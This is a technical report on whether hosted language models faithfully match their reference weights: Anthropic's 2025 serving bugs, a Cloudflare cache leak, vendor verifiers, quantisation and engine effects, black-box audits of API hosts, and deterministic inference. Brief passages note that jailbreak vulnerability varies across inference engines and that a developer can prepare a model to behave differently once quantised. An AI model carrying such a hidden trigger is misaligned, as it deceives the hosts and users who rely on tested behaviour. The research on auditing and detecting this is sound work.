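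Claude runs on NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Customers reach it through Anthropic's apps and programming interface (the Claude API), or through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Most of what outsiders know about the faults comes from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025.

| | Wrong servers | Corrupted output | Faulty top-k selection |
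|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 |
| Platforms | Mostly Anthropic's own, with a little on Bedrock and Vertex AI | Claude API on TPUs | Claude API on TPUs |
| Start | 5 August | 25 August | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both) |
| Repair | 4 to 18 September, depending on platform | 2 September | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) |
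| Share of requests | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Not published | Not published |

### Short requests on long-context servers

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. In August 2025, Anthropic was preparing to offer Sonnet 4 with a window of one million tokens and had configured some servers for it. From 5 August, the routing software sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to those servers by mistake. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they balanced load between servers, which sent many more short requests there. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

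Anthropic doesn't explain why these servers gave worse replies. Developers often extend a context window by stretching the way the model encodes each token's position, which can make the model slightly worse on short texts, and this may have happened here.

The problem affected a larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Even at the initial rate of 0.8% of requests, someone who sent 45 messages would have had a 30% chance of this if each message were routed independently. But the routing was "sticky", so if a user's first message went to the wrong server, the next ones probably did too. Some people therefore had long stretches of poor replies while others noticed nothing.

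The problem was much rarer on the cloud services. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out to its own platforms and Vertex AI by 16 September. FAUN.dev, a site for software developers, dates the Bedrock fix to 18 September.

### Thai words in English answers

On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers behind the Claude API. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear in that context. If the software picked that token, an English answer could include a Thai or Chinese word, or code could contain an obvious syntax error.

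A fault like this can affect many replies even if it makes few tokens wrong. If one token in 10,000 were wrong, nearly 10% of 1,000-token replies would contain an error. A reader can usually ignore a stray word in prose, but a single wrong character can stop a program from working.

In an early notice quoted by the blogger Willison, Anthropic said that a rollout of its inference stack had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, from 25 to 28 August. Those dates match this fault. The fault affected Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. The company has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. The test should catch foreign words but would presumably miss a misplaced bracket.

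### How top-k selection works

The third fault affected how the software picks a token. Most tokens make no sense in a given place, so the software removes the improbable ones before it draws one at random. In top-p sampling, it keeps tokens in order from the most probable down until their total probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999 at Anthropic. Suppose six tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.25, 0.1, 0.045, 0.004 and 0.001. With a threshold of 0.99, the software keeps the first four, which add up to 0.995, and draws one of those.

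This requires the tokens in order of probability. Sorting them takes time, partly because Claude is split across tens of chips or more and each holds only some of the data. Top-k selection saves work by finding only the k most probable tokens.

Approximate top-k is faster still. A common method divides the tokens into groups, keeps the most probable token from each group, and sorts only those. If the second and third most probable tokens are in the same group, the third is lost. A correct program always keeps the most probable token overall, because it is also the most probable in its group. Anthropic was willing to accept mistakes among the least probable tokens, but on TPUs the compiled program sometimes dropped the most probable one.

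In the example, losing the first token would raise the second one's chance from 25% to more than 60%. The result is worse when one token has nearly all the probability. If the software drops a closing bracket with a probability of 0.999, it will output a token with a probability of at most 0.001 instead, which is probably a mistake.

### A workaround that hid the deeper fault

Anthropic's engineers had already noticed in December 2024 that the most probable token sometimes disappeared on TPUs when the temperature was zero. Temperature controls randomness, and at zero the software should always choose the most probable token. The engineers added a workaround.

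The cause was mixed precision. Claude computes these probabilities in BF16, the 16-bit format that Qi and colleagues blamed for unstable reinforcement learning, but the TPU's vector processor is built for 32-bit numbers. XLA, the TPU's compiler, therefore converts some operations to 32 bits to make them run faster and leaves others in 16. A compiler setting that is on by default allows this.

A simplified example shows how mixing precisions can lose a token. Near 0.4, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.002 apart. Suppose the two most probable tokens have probabilities of 0.4010 and 0.4000, which both round to about 0.4004 in BF16. One operation finds the highest probability in 32 bits, which is 0.4010. The next operation removes every token below that value but reads the 16-bit copies, so it removes both tokens. Either precision would have worked if both operations had used it.

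By 11 August 2025, the engineers had reproduced the problem in a small program and concluded that the compiler was behaving as designed. Later that month they deployed new sampling code that dealt with the precision mismatch. They also removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause.

But the workaround had also been hiding the separate bug in approximate top-k, which now affected users. The bug produced completely wrong results, but only for some model configurations and batch sizes (a batch is a group of requests that a server processes together). Since batch size can depend on how busy a server is, a prompt could fail on one attempt and work on the next. The bug also came and went depending on which operations ran before and after approximate top-k, and on whether engineers had switched on debugging tools.

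The same code gave correct results on a conventional processor, and these could have served as a reference. EASA's IMP-06 would also have an applicant list properties such as "the most probable token must always remain a candidate" and verify them after conversion. Testing this property on TPUs at every batch size used in service could have revealed both the precision mismatch and the compiler bug, whereas a general compiler test might never have used a batch size that triggered the bug.

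Anthropic reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports consistent with the same bug. The engineers couldn't reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. They then replaced approximate top-k with the exact version, which no longer slowed the system down as much as it once had. They also moved some further operations to 32 bits and worked with the XLA team on the compiler.

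### Why the usual checks failed

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Before releasing a change widely, the company normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try the model, and deploys the change to a small "canary" group.

The benchmarks were too noisy to detect the faults reliably. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests and halves the score on those from 80% to 40%, the average falls by only about 0.3 points. Anthropic adds that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that marks only the final answer may miss a stray word halfway through. Tests also have to follow the same route as users' requests, because a benchmark that runs directly on a correctly configured server can't detect a routing error.

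Canary releases are best at revealing faults that appear soon after a change and affect a large share of the canary group. The routing error affected few requests for over three weeks, then grew because of a different change. The top-k bug depended on batch size, so a canary server with lighter traffic might not have triggered it.

User reports conflicted because the three faults affected different models and platforms at different rates. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which seemed routine.

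Anthropic's privacy rules limit when and how its engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often lacked the examples they needed to reproduce a fault. This helps explain the slow work on the second and third faults. It is a weaker explanation for the first, because a log of each request's length and server type would have shown short requests on long-context servers without anyone reading the conversations.

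Anthropic says it has since developed evaluations that more reliably tell working implementations from broken ones, and that it will run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. It also promised better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy, and asked users to keep reporting problems.

### Later faults at OpenAI and Cloudflare

OpenAI ran a similar investigation into Codex, its programming agent, after complaints in autumn 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team found several small causes, two of them in the serving stack, and no single large one.

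The first was hardware. The team evaluated each type of hardware in use, found slightly worse performance on some older machines, and removed them. The second was a bug in constrained sampling, which keeps the model's output in a required format by ruling out tokens that would break it. The bug, which affected less than 0.25% of sessions, produced sequences of tokens unlike those the model had learned from, and the model sometimes switched language mid-sentence. To users, this would have looked much like the Thai words in Anthropic's case, though the cause was different.

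During the investigation, the team addressed the problem of contradictory complaints by changing the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. They also moved all of OpenAI's internal use of Codex to the setup that customers had, and removed more than 60 optional settings to reduce the number of possible causes.

A more serious fault occurred at Cloudflare, which runs open models for other companies. From 27 August to 9 September 2026, replies from its copy of GLM-5.3 could include text from other customers' requests. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) traces this to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang, an open-source inference engine. *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains the sequence of events.

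As a model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results in memory called the KV cache so it doesn't have to reread the text for each new token. Cloudflare used one group of GPUs to read prompts and another to write replies. It accepted prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the cache on the reading GPUs held only 681,280. Cloudflare knew about the gap and assumed that SGLang would return an error for prompts too long for the cache.

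SGLang rejected them, but it replaced each one internally with a one-token placeholder, which continued through the system. The reading GPUs filled one block of memory for the placeholder. The writing GPUs then read every block reserved for the original prompt. The remaining blocks still contained data from earlier requests, so the customer received a fluent answer based partly on someone else's text.

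This happened in 155 replies. Cloudflare's tests had checked speed and status codes but not the content of the replies. Another SGLang user had reported the bug on 6 July but described it as nonsense output rather than a leak. An outside security researcher alerted Cloudflare on 8 September (Baba Aissa, 2026, *Chez Cloudflare, un modèle d'IA a renvoyé à certains clients le contenu*).

Cloudflare already had a safeguard for shared memory, described in its *Smaller, faster, safer*. The software tags each cache block and checks that a request reads only blocks assigned to it, which slows the system by less than 1%. The check probably wouldn't have stopped the leak even if it had been running, because the blocks did belong to the right request and only their contents were old. SGLang offers a checksum that compares the data sent with the data received, but leaves it off by default because it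 slows the system down.

### When the product changes instead

Users can see the same symptoms even when the serving stack is working properly. In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three product changes. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, which made Claude seem forgetful. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, and one evaluation later showed a 3% drop. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April.

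The company says its API and inference layer were unaffected, so a developer who sent the same complete prompt and settings directly to the API would have got normal replies. Comparing the trained model with the inference model would not have revealed the faults either, because the model was responding correctly to worse instructions or a shortened history. Assurance for a finished product has to cover these inputs as well as the model.

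### Keeping different chips equivalent

Anthropic says it has "strict equivalence standards" for running Claude on its three kinds of chip, and that any infrastructure change requires validation across all platforms and configurations. It aims to give users replies of the same quality whichever platform handles the request. This is a looser requirement than identical bits or probabilities, because two versions could give different answers that are equally good. It still needs a measure and a tolerance set in advance, as under EASA's IMP-01, and Anthropic hasn't published either.

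The repair also changed the model's behaviour slightly. Anthropic warns that exact top-k may change which tokens near the top-p threshold are included, and that a few users may need to adjust their settings.

The second and third faults affected only TPUs, so the other two kinds of chip could have served as a reference. Engineers could send the same prompts to all three, at the batch sizes used in service, and compare the distributions of replies. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that outside commentators focused on the difficulty of running a service on three platforms. That difficulty is real, but a provider with only one kind of chip could not make a similar comparison.

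Cloudflare gives more detail about its comparisons, though they are between number formats rather than chips. For GLM 5.2, it stores the weights as 4-bit integers on the GPUs that write replies and as 8-bit floating-point numbers on the GPUs that read prompts, so each reply depends on two versions of the weights. On a set of mathematics problems, the 8-bit version scored 94.39% and the 4-bit version 93.56%. For Kimi K2.6, halving the precision of the cache lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 80.29% to 79.29%. Cloudflare calls the versions indistinguishable in both cases, but it published only average scores, not the number of answers that changed.

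Anthropic's customers couldn't make even this comparison. They couldn't see which chip had produced a reply or find out how many requests the second and third faults had affected. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice dated 9 September, listed Sonnet 4 among the models affected by a bug that also hit Haiku 3.5. Eight days later, the company said it had been unable to reproduce the top-k bug on Sonnet 4. Customers also couldn't verify its statement that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Fortune (2026) quotes a user who welcomed the explanation of the 2026 problems but still didn't trust it. Customers don't have Claude's weights, so they can't run a reference copy and compare its replies with those of the deployed model.

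## One open model on many hosts

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with enough GPUs can run a reference copy. Many companies sell access to nominally the same model, and an outsider can send the same requests to all of them. Willison (2026) reported that by late July 2026, OpenRouter, which forwards requests to other companies' servers, already offered Moonshot AI's new Kimi K3 from seven hosts.

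Such comparisons have turned up large differences. In August 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at several hosts. The blogger ndurner, in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, reports that the copy on Amazon Bedrock scored 6.3 points below the leading host on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, though later scores were higher. Luck is unlikely to explain the gaps on the AIME mathematics competition, where the firm averaged 32 runs per host (Willison, 2025, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*). But a host can't tell from a low score what to repair. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, designed a narrower check.

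### What the K2 Vendor Verifier measures

Kimi K2 often works as an agent and calls tools, which means it writes structured requests to programs such as a search engine. After complaints about tool calls, Moonshot AI began to publish comparisons of the companies that host the model. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* describes the method, in which Moonshot sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the results with those from its own service.

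One measure, similarity, reflects whether the host's copy calls a tool on the same requests as the official service. In a test in November 2025, the official service called a tool on 1,274 requests. The same model on vLLM, an open-source inference engine, did so on 1,325. The published rates imply that the two agreed on 1,086 of these calls, which gives

similarity = 2 × 1,086 / (1,325 + 1,274) = 83.6%

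The other measure is the share of calls in a valid format, with every required field present and of the right type.

K2 picks its tokens partly at random, so even the official service's results vary between runs. Repeated runs of K2 0905 had an average similarity of 84% and a minimum of 82.71%, and Moonshot set the pass mark at 80%. For K2 Thinking, a reasoning version tested at a higher temperature, the average was 76% and the pass mark is 73%. Similarity measures only the decision to call a tool, so a host whose copy searched for the wrong thing would still pass.

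The table shows some of the results from 15 November 2025.

| Model and service | Similarity | Tool calls | Valid format |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 0905, official | reference | 1,274 | 100% |
| K2 0905, DeepInfra | at least 80% | 1,365 | 100% |
| K2 0905, Together | at least 80% | 1,266 | 71.96% |
| K2 0905, Groq | 69.52% | 1,042 | 100% |
| K2 0905, Nebius | 50.60% | 644 | 84.47% |
| K2 Thinking, official | reference | 1,958 | 100% |
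| K2 Thinking, NovitaAI | 72.22% | 1,778 | 96.46% |
| K2 Thinking, Chutes | 68.10% | 3,657 | 83.05% |

Nebius's copy called tools too rarely, on only about 38% of the requests where the official service did, while Chutes's copy called them too often, on 91% of all requests. Groq's calls were all valid, but it too often made them on the wrong requests. NovitaAI passed with a perfect format score on K2 0905 and fell just short on K2 Thinking, so a host's result for one model does not reliably predict its result for another.

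### Faults between the weights and the user

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's account, shows where such gaps can come from. On the first attempt, K2 0905 on vLLM made 248 tool calls in 4,000 requests, 218 of them valid. The official service made nearly 1,300, all valid. The engineer traced most of the gap to the chat template, which turns a conversation into the text the model reads, and to the parser, which turns the model's text back into a tool call.

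A prompt should end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, but vLLM left it out of K2's prompts. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only the settings that a model's template code explicitly names, and K2's code accepted the setting for this marker without naming it. Without the marker, the model often continued the conversation in plain text.

Empty messages caused another fault. vLLM converted an empty message into a list, but K2's template was written for text, so it copied the list's programming notation into the prompt.

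The parser was also too strict about labels. K2 should label a call in the form "functions.search:2". If the conversation contained labels from another system, such as "search:0", the model sometimes copied their format, and vLLM then discarded a call that was otherwise correct. Moonshot's service avoids this by rewriting old labels before passing them to the model.

After Moonshot corrected its templates, the number of valid calls on vLLM rose from 218 to 1,007, but 318 calls were still invalid. In some, the model had called a tool that appeared earlier in the conversation but wasn't available for the current request. Moonshot's service has a component called the Enforcer that prevents such calls while the model is generating output, but vLLM had no equivalent.

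Comparing the trained model with the inference model on identical tokens would not have revealed any of this, as with the Claude Code faults of 2026. *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model* (2026) describes a related problem in vLLM and SGLang, which recognise a tool call only if the operator has selected the right parser. Identical weights can therefore appear to have different abilities.

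The official service therefore includes more than the published weights, so a host could run those weights perfectly and still fail. On K2 0905, plain vLLM scored 76.00% for valid format and plain SGLang scored 73.13%. Four commercial hosts scored between 71.96% and 72.86%. Their only problem may have been the lack of an Enforcer, but Moonshot AI doesn't report which software each host used.

### From tool calls to a wider check

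The improvement in vLLM is the clearest effect of publication. Evidence about the hosts is weaker. In an early round, one host was 38.45 points behind the official service, according to ndurner, but that round measured similarity differently from the November round, so the two rounds don't establish a trend.

Moonshot AI has published half of the test set so that others can repeat the comparison, and EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* builds a 2,000-prompt version into a general testing package. Hosts can use the published half to find faults in their service, but a less honest host could also tune its service to those prompts.

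Moonshot has a commercial interest too, since it competes with the companies it grades and its own service can't fail a test in which it is the reference. Its leverage has since grown. Willison notes that the Kimi K3 licence requires any hosting business with revenue above $20 million over 12 months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. It is unclear whether these agreements include accuracy requirements.

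In 2026 Moonshot replaced the tool-call test with a broader one, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which it released alongside Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many of the poor benchmark scores users had reported came from wrong sampling settings. The company began enforcing a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p threshold of 0.95 in thinking mode on its own service, but then still found widespread differences between its service and other hosts.

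The new verifier first checks that a host enforces the right settings. It then runs two image tests, one of which takes five minutes and can expose a broken image pipeline early. Another test uses AIME problems, which require very long answers and can reveal cache faults and quantisation damage that short tests miss. The verifier also includes the old tool-call test and a programming test, but Moonshot hasn't published the code for the programming test. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so a host could run it before a release but would struggle to run it after every small change. Moonshot promised a public leaderboard but published only its own scores with the announcement.

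### The same 16-bit weights on different engines

Moonshot's tests can't separate an engine's effect from everything else a host does. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) isolated that effect by running five models in FP16 on the same GPU, with the same prompts and no random sampling. It compared five engines with a reference, Hugging Face's Transformers library.

The largest gap was 16.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K. A small DeepSeek reasoning model scored 78.47% on the reference and 61.87% on Ollama, a popular engine for running models locally. Ollama had added an extra start marker to the prompt, even though the researchers had configured it to leave the text unchanged. It also applied a default penalty for repeated words, which is harmful in mathematics because a worked solution has to repeat its numbers. Removing the marker raised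 the score by 7.35 points, and switching off the penalty raised it by 11.67.

Ordinary numerical differences had smaller and less predictable effects. One engine broke exact ties between tokens arbitrarily. Several reused stored computations from earlier prompts, which changes the order in which numbers are added. Either could change a GPQA Diamond score by about 3.5 points for some models and not at all for others. The test has only 198 questions, so 3.5 points is a net change of seven answers.

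Answers often changed more than scores did. Two versions of a model that both score 80% can disagree on up to 40% of the questions, if each misses only questions the other gets right. On GSM8K, the DeepSeek model's answers on Ollama differed from the reference on 27.37% of the questions, while the scores differed by 16.6 points.

The DeepSeek model's vulnerability also varied by 8.9 points across engines on JailbreakBench, which tests whether prompts can trick a model into answering harmful requests. A developer's safety results for one engine may therefore not hold at a host that uses another, even if both engines run the weights at full 16-bit precision.

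### What fewer bits change

Hosts also have a financial reason to quantise, because a model stored in 8 bits needs half the memory of a 16-bit one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared five models with their 8-bit floating-point versions.

| Model | MMLU (general knowledge), original → 8-bit | GSM8K, original → 8-bit | MATH (competition problems), original → 8-bit |
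|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 78.17 → 77.84 | 88.36 → 87.49 | 35.57 → 35.61 |
| Qwen2 72B | 82.17 → 81.99 | 86.83 → 86.85 | 37.40 → 37.66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.86 → 71.89 | 81.84 → 79.51 | 33.34 → 32.56 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.76 → 62.30 | 65.43 → 61.64 | 20.43 → 15.24 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.12 → 58.70 | 35.96 → 32.30 | 9.01 → 7.62 |

For the two large models, the loss is negligible. The researchers also trained text classifiers to tell the 8-bit versions' replies from the originals', but the classifiers did no better than chance. The same kind of classifier can tell different companies' models apart about 98% of the time.

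The small models look worse on mathematics, with Llama 3 8B losing five points on MATH. But the 8-bit version's four runs gave exactly the same score, which is odd for a model that samples at random, so the result may amount to a single run.

These averages don't show how many individual answers changed, and they don't cover safety. Cai and colleagues warn that quantisation might affect safety, but their benchmarks test only knowledge and reasoning. Pape and colleagues measured jailbreaks but kept every model at 16 bits, so neither study measured how refusals change at 8 or 4 bits. The effect of the engine alone is reason enough for a host to rerun safety tests on a quantised copy rather than infer its safety from a steady mathematics score. A malicious developer can also prepare a model to behave differently once a host quantises it.

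A host can serve a model in few bits and still match the original. Kimi K2.6's official weights are 4-bit integers, according to Moonshot AI's model documentation, *Kimi K2.6*, so a host that serves them in 4 bits uses the developer's own precision.

### Comparing samples of replies

Customers usually can't see a host's number format or engine, so researchers have looked for tests that need only the replies. One is Model Equality Testing, in which Gao and colleagues compare a batch of the host's replies with a batch from the reference weights. Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), depends on how similar pairs of replies are:

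MMD = (average similarity of two reference replies) + (average similarity of two host replies) − 2 × (average similarity of a reference reply and a host reply)

Similarity here is the number of positions at which two replies have the same token or character. Suppose a prompt allows only the one-token answers "yes" and "no". The reference returns "yes" 80% of the time and the host 60%. Two reference replies match with probability 0.68, two host replies with probability 0.52, and a reference reply and a host reply with probability 0.56. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. It would be zero if both returned "yes" equally often.

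Small samples never give exactly zero, so the tester needs to know how large a value chance could produce. The tester can estimate this by shuffling the replies between the two piles many times and recalculating the value each time. If almost no shuffle gives a value as large as the original, the tester concludes that the host's distribution differs.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test detected altered models with a median probability of 77.4%. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one host) from nine companies, all serving Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints differed from Meta's weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, and Perplexity's copy of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

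These figures are now history, and the test can't say why an endpoint failed. A pass is ambiguous too. Together AI disclosed that it quantised models, yet all its endpoints passed, so either the changes were tiny or the test missed them. (One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and says that no host saw the results before publication.)

Comparing replies position by position can also miss differences between models. If one model always answers "heads heads" or "tails tails", another always answers "heads tails" or "tails heads", and each word is equally common at each position, the MMD is zero although the models never give the same reply. The test can also flag a model that is the same. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that it flagged a copy of Mistral 7B in every trial because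 the host dropped a space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one. With the space restored, the detection rate fell to 21%.

### How small a change a test can find

Zhu and colleagues proposed a test that takes one reply per prompt from the host and 100 from the reference model. It scores each reply by how unlikely its tokens are under the reference model, then finds where the host's reply ranks among the 100. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. If the ranks cluster at one end, the models differ.

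The researchers simulated hosts that answer a share of requests with a quantised copy of the model, and averaged the detection rate over shares from 0% to 100%. The test allows 5% false alarms, so guessing would score about 0.05.

| Model | 4-bit copy | 8-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.642 | 0.132 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.586 | 0.049 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.392 | 0.049 |

The MMD test did little better on the 8-bit copies, with scores between 0.043 and 0.158. Cai and colleagues also found it weak on small 8-bit models. It worked better on large ones, but did no better than chance when only a fifth of the replies came from the 8-bit copy.

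An 8-bit copy that a hundred replies can't reveal is probably harmless for ordinary conversation, which is what Zhu and colleagues sampled. It may still differ in rare behaviour, which a hundred prompts would probably miss.

### Honest hosts that look different

These tests assume that the tester knows the host's sampling settings. But hosts choose their own temperature, repetition penalties and hidden instructions, often without documenting them, and any of these can make an honest host appear dishonest.

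*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes IRIS, an audit designed to ignore such choices. It flagged a different underlying model in 78% of audits and a small temperature change in only 8%. But it also flagged a switch between minimal and high reasoning effort in 61%, so a customer who got a positive result would still have to ask the host what had changed.

In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) consider a host that secretly answers a tenth of its requests with a cheaper model. They recalibrated versions of the MMD and rank tests to tolerate legitimate differences in settings. With 200 requests, neither test ever detected the substitution.

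Their own test first works out how surprising each reply is to the claimed model:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

If a reply has a surprise of 80, and the model's own replies would average 60 with a standard deviation of 5, then z is 4. A higher temperature raises the surprise of nearly every reply, so the test fits one temperature to the whole batch to cancel the shift. A substitute model produces some replies that remain unusual at any temperature. The test counts the replies with z above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest host's settings would produce.

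On 26 honest endpoints, the test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 200 requests, the test detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It did badly when the substitute was the previous release of the same model from the developer's own platform. On long replies, it detected this substitution at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the replies came from the older release.

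The test's results depend heavily on its list of honest settings. When Mei and colleagues left repetition and similar penalties off the list, the test wrongly flagged the model developer's own service in 27% of audits on short replies. The list also includes 4-bit and 8-bit weights, so 4-bit endpoints passed on short replies. An auditor who regards 4-bit weights as a breach of contract would need a different list. The customer and the host have to agree in advance on what counts as the same model, because statistics can't determine this.

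A determined host can also evade detection by recognising well-known benchmark questions and sending only those to the genuine model, as Cai and colleagues point out. Asking the model what it is doesn't help, because a hidden instruction can make it claim another identity. Comparing exact text at temperature zero fails too, because replies can differ without any deception. Over 100 prompts, the replies from several hosts never exactly matched those of a local copy. The probability that the model assigns to each token is much better evidence, but many hosts don't disclose it.

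For models with secret weights, the only available reference is the official service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Model Equality Testing in this way on "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer models such as GPT-5. At one shadow API, the replies sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both differed measurably from the official ones. According to the paper, passing the test wouldn't prove that a service is faithful, since the test covers only the replies sampled. The test also can't detect a fault in the official service, because that service supplies the reference.

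## Repeatable inference and checks on what was run

A customer could check a host much more easily if a model always gave the same reply to the same prompt, because the customer could run the prompt on a trusted copy and compare the replies. But replies differ even at a temperature of zero, when chance should play no part.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, measured how much a model's replies to the same prompt vary. The lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so a rounding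 difference that changes one token can change the rest of the reply.

### Why other users' requests change the reply

Some GPU kernels add up their cores' results in the order the cores finish, which is unpredictable. This is a common explanation for why inference results vary between runs, but Thinking Machines Lab points out that the kernels that normally run a language model don't work this way. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same bits every time.

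The same request can get different replies because the batch size varies. A server's kernels split their sums differently for large and small batches, which changes the rounding. When a batch has hundreds of requests, each core can compute whole sums by itself. That would leave most cores idle in a batch of only a few, so a fast kernel cuts each sum into parts, shares them among the cores and adds the partial results. The same set of requests would always give the same replies, but a user cannot control who else is using the server, so from the user's side the reply varies at random.

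A batch-invariant kernel adds up the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of the batch. The lab had to rewrite three operations.

Normalisation, which rescales a list of numbers by their typical size, was the easiest operation to make batch-invariant because it needs only one sum per token. The batch-invariant version always computes each sum on a single core. This leaves some cores idle when the batch is small, but a small batch doesn't take long anyway.

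In matrix multiplication, a kernel divides the output into tiles and gives each core a tile. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers makes only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to keep a large GPU busy, so standard libraries may also divide each sum among several cores. For small batches, they may switch to different chip instructions, which can add numbers in a different order. The lab used one fixed configuration for every size and was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library.

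Attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones, is harder because its sums grow with the length of the text. The kernel has to split the work for a long conversation across cores, or one core would do it all while the others waited. For 1,000 earlier tokens, a standard kernel might use four pieces of 250 on a quiet server and two pieces of 500 on a busy one. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number. With a size of 256, it always makes three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

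The KV cache can also change the order in which an attention kernel adds values. Suppose the kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If it processes the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones, whereas all 128 tokens together fill exactly four. The lab therefore writes the new tokens' data into the cache before attention starts, so the layout is always the same.

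With these kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. To measure the slowdown, the lab requested 1,000 short replies from a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on one GPU. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds. The first repeatable version took 55 seconds, and an improved attention kernel reduced that to 42 seconds, 62% longer than standard vLLM.

### Support and cost in 2026

vLLM and SGLang, the two main open-source inference engines, now offer a repeatable mode. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still labels the feature as beta and lists support for NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips. Its edition for Huawei's Ascend chips covers two product generations and requires a special operator library. The mode described in SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* supports chips from the same four makers and also works above temperature zero, where a seed supplied with the request fixes the random draws.

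NVIDIA has added a setting to one of its programming libraries that can make a sum come out identically on different GPU models. Large sums take 20% to 30% longer with this setting, which so far covers only sums and similar operations. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels for every stage from pretraining to inference and reports that their overhead is minimal.

The slowdown is larger in the standard engines. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported that SGLang's repeatable mode was 34% slower on average in a test on fixed sets of 256 requests, and recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) simulated live traffic to two models, the larger with 70 billion weights, on four GPUs. SGLang's repeatable mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per token as its standard mode,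 and vLLM's took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long. The largest slowdowns occurred when requests arrived faster than the servers could answer them, so the queue kept growing.

*LLM-42* (2026) shows that a single request for repeatable output can force its whole batch onto slower kernels, including requests that don't need it. This cut throughput by 56% in the paper's example.

Newer methods add much less overhead. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results start to vary when the engine uses the batch size to choose between them. Their system, Detent, takes the few values on which that choice depends, tunes them for the expected traffic, and then fixes them. It adds 4% to 17% to the time per token. If the traffic changes and the operator doesn't retune, inference can become much slower. In the worst case, long documents took more than four times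 as long with settings tuned for short chats.

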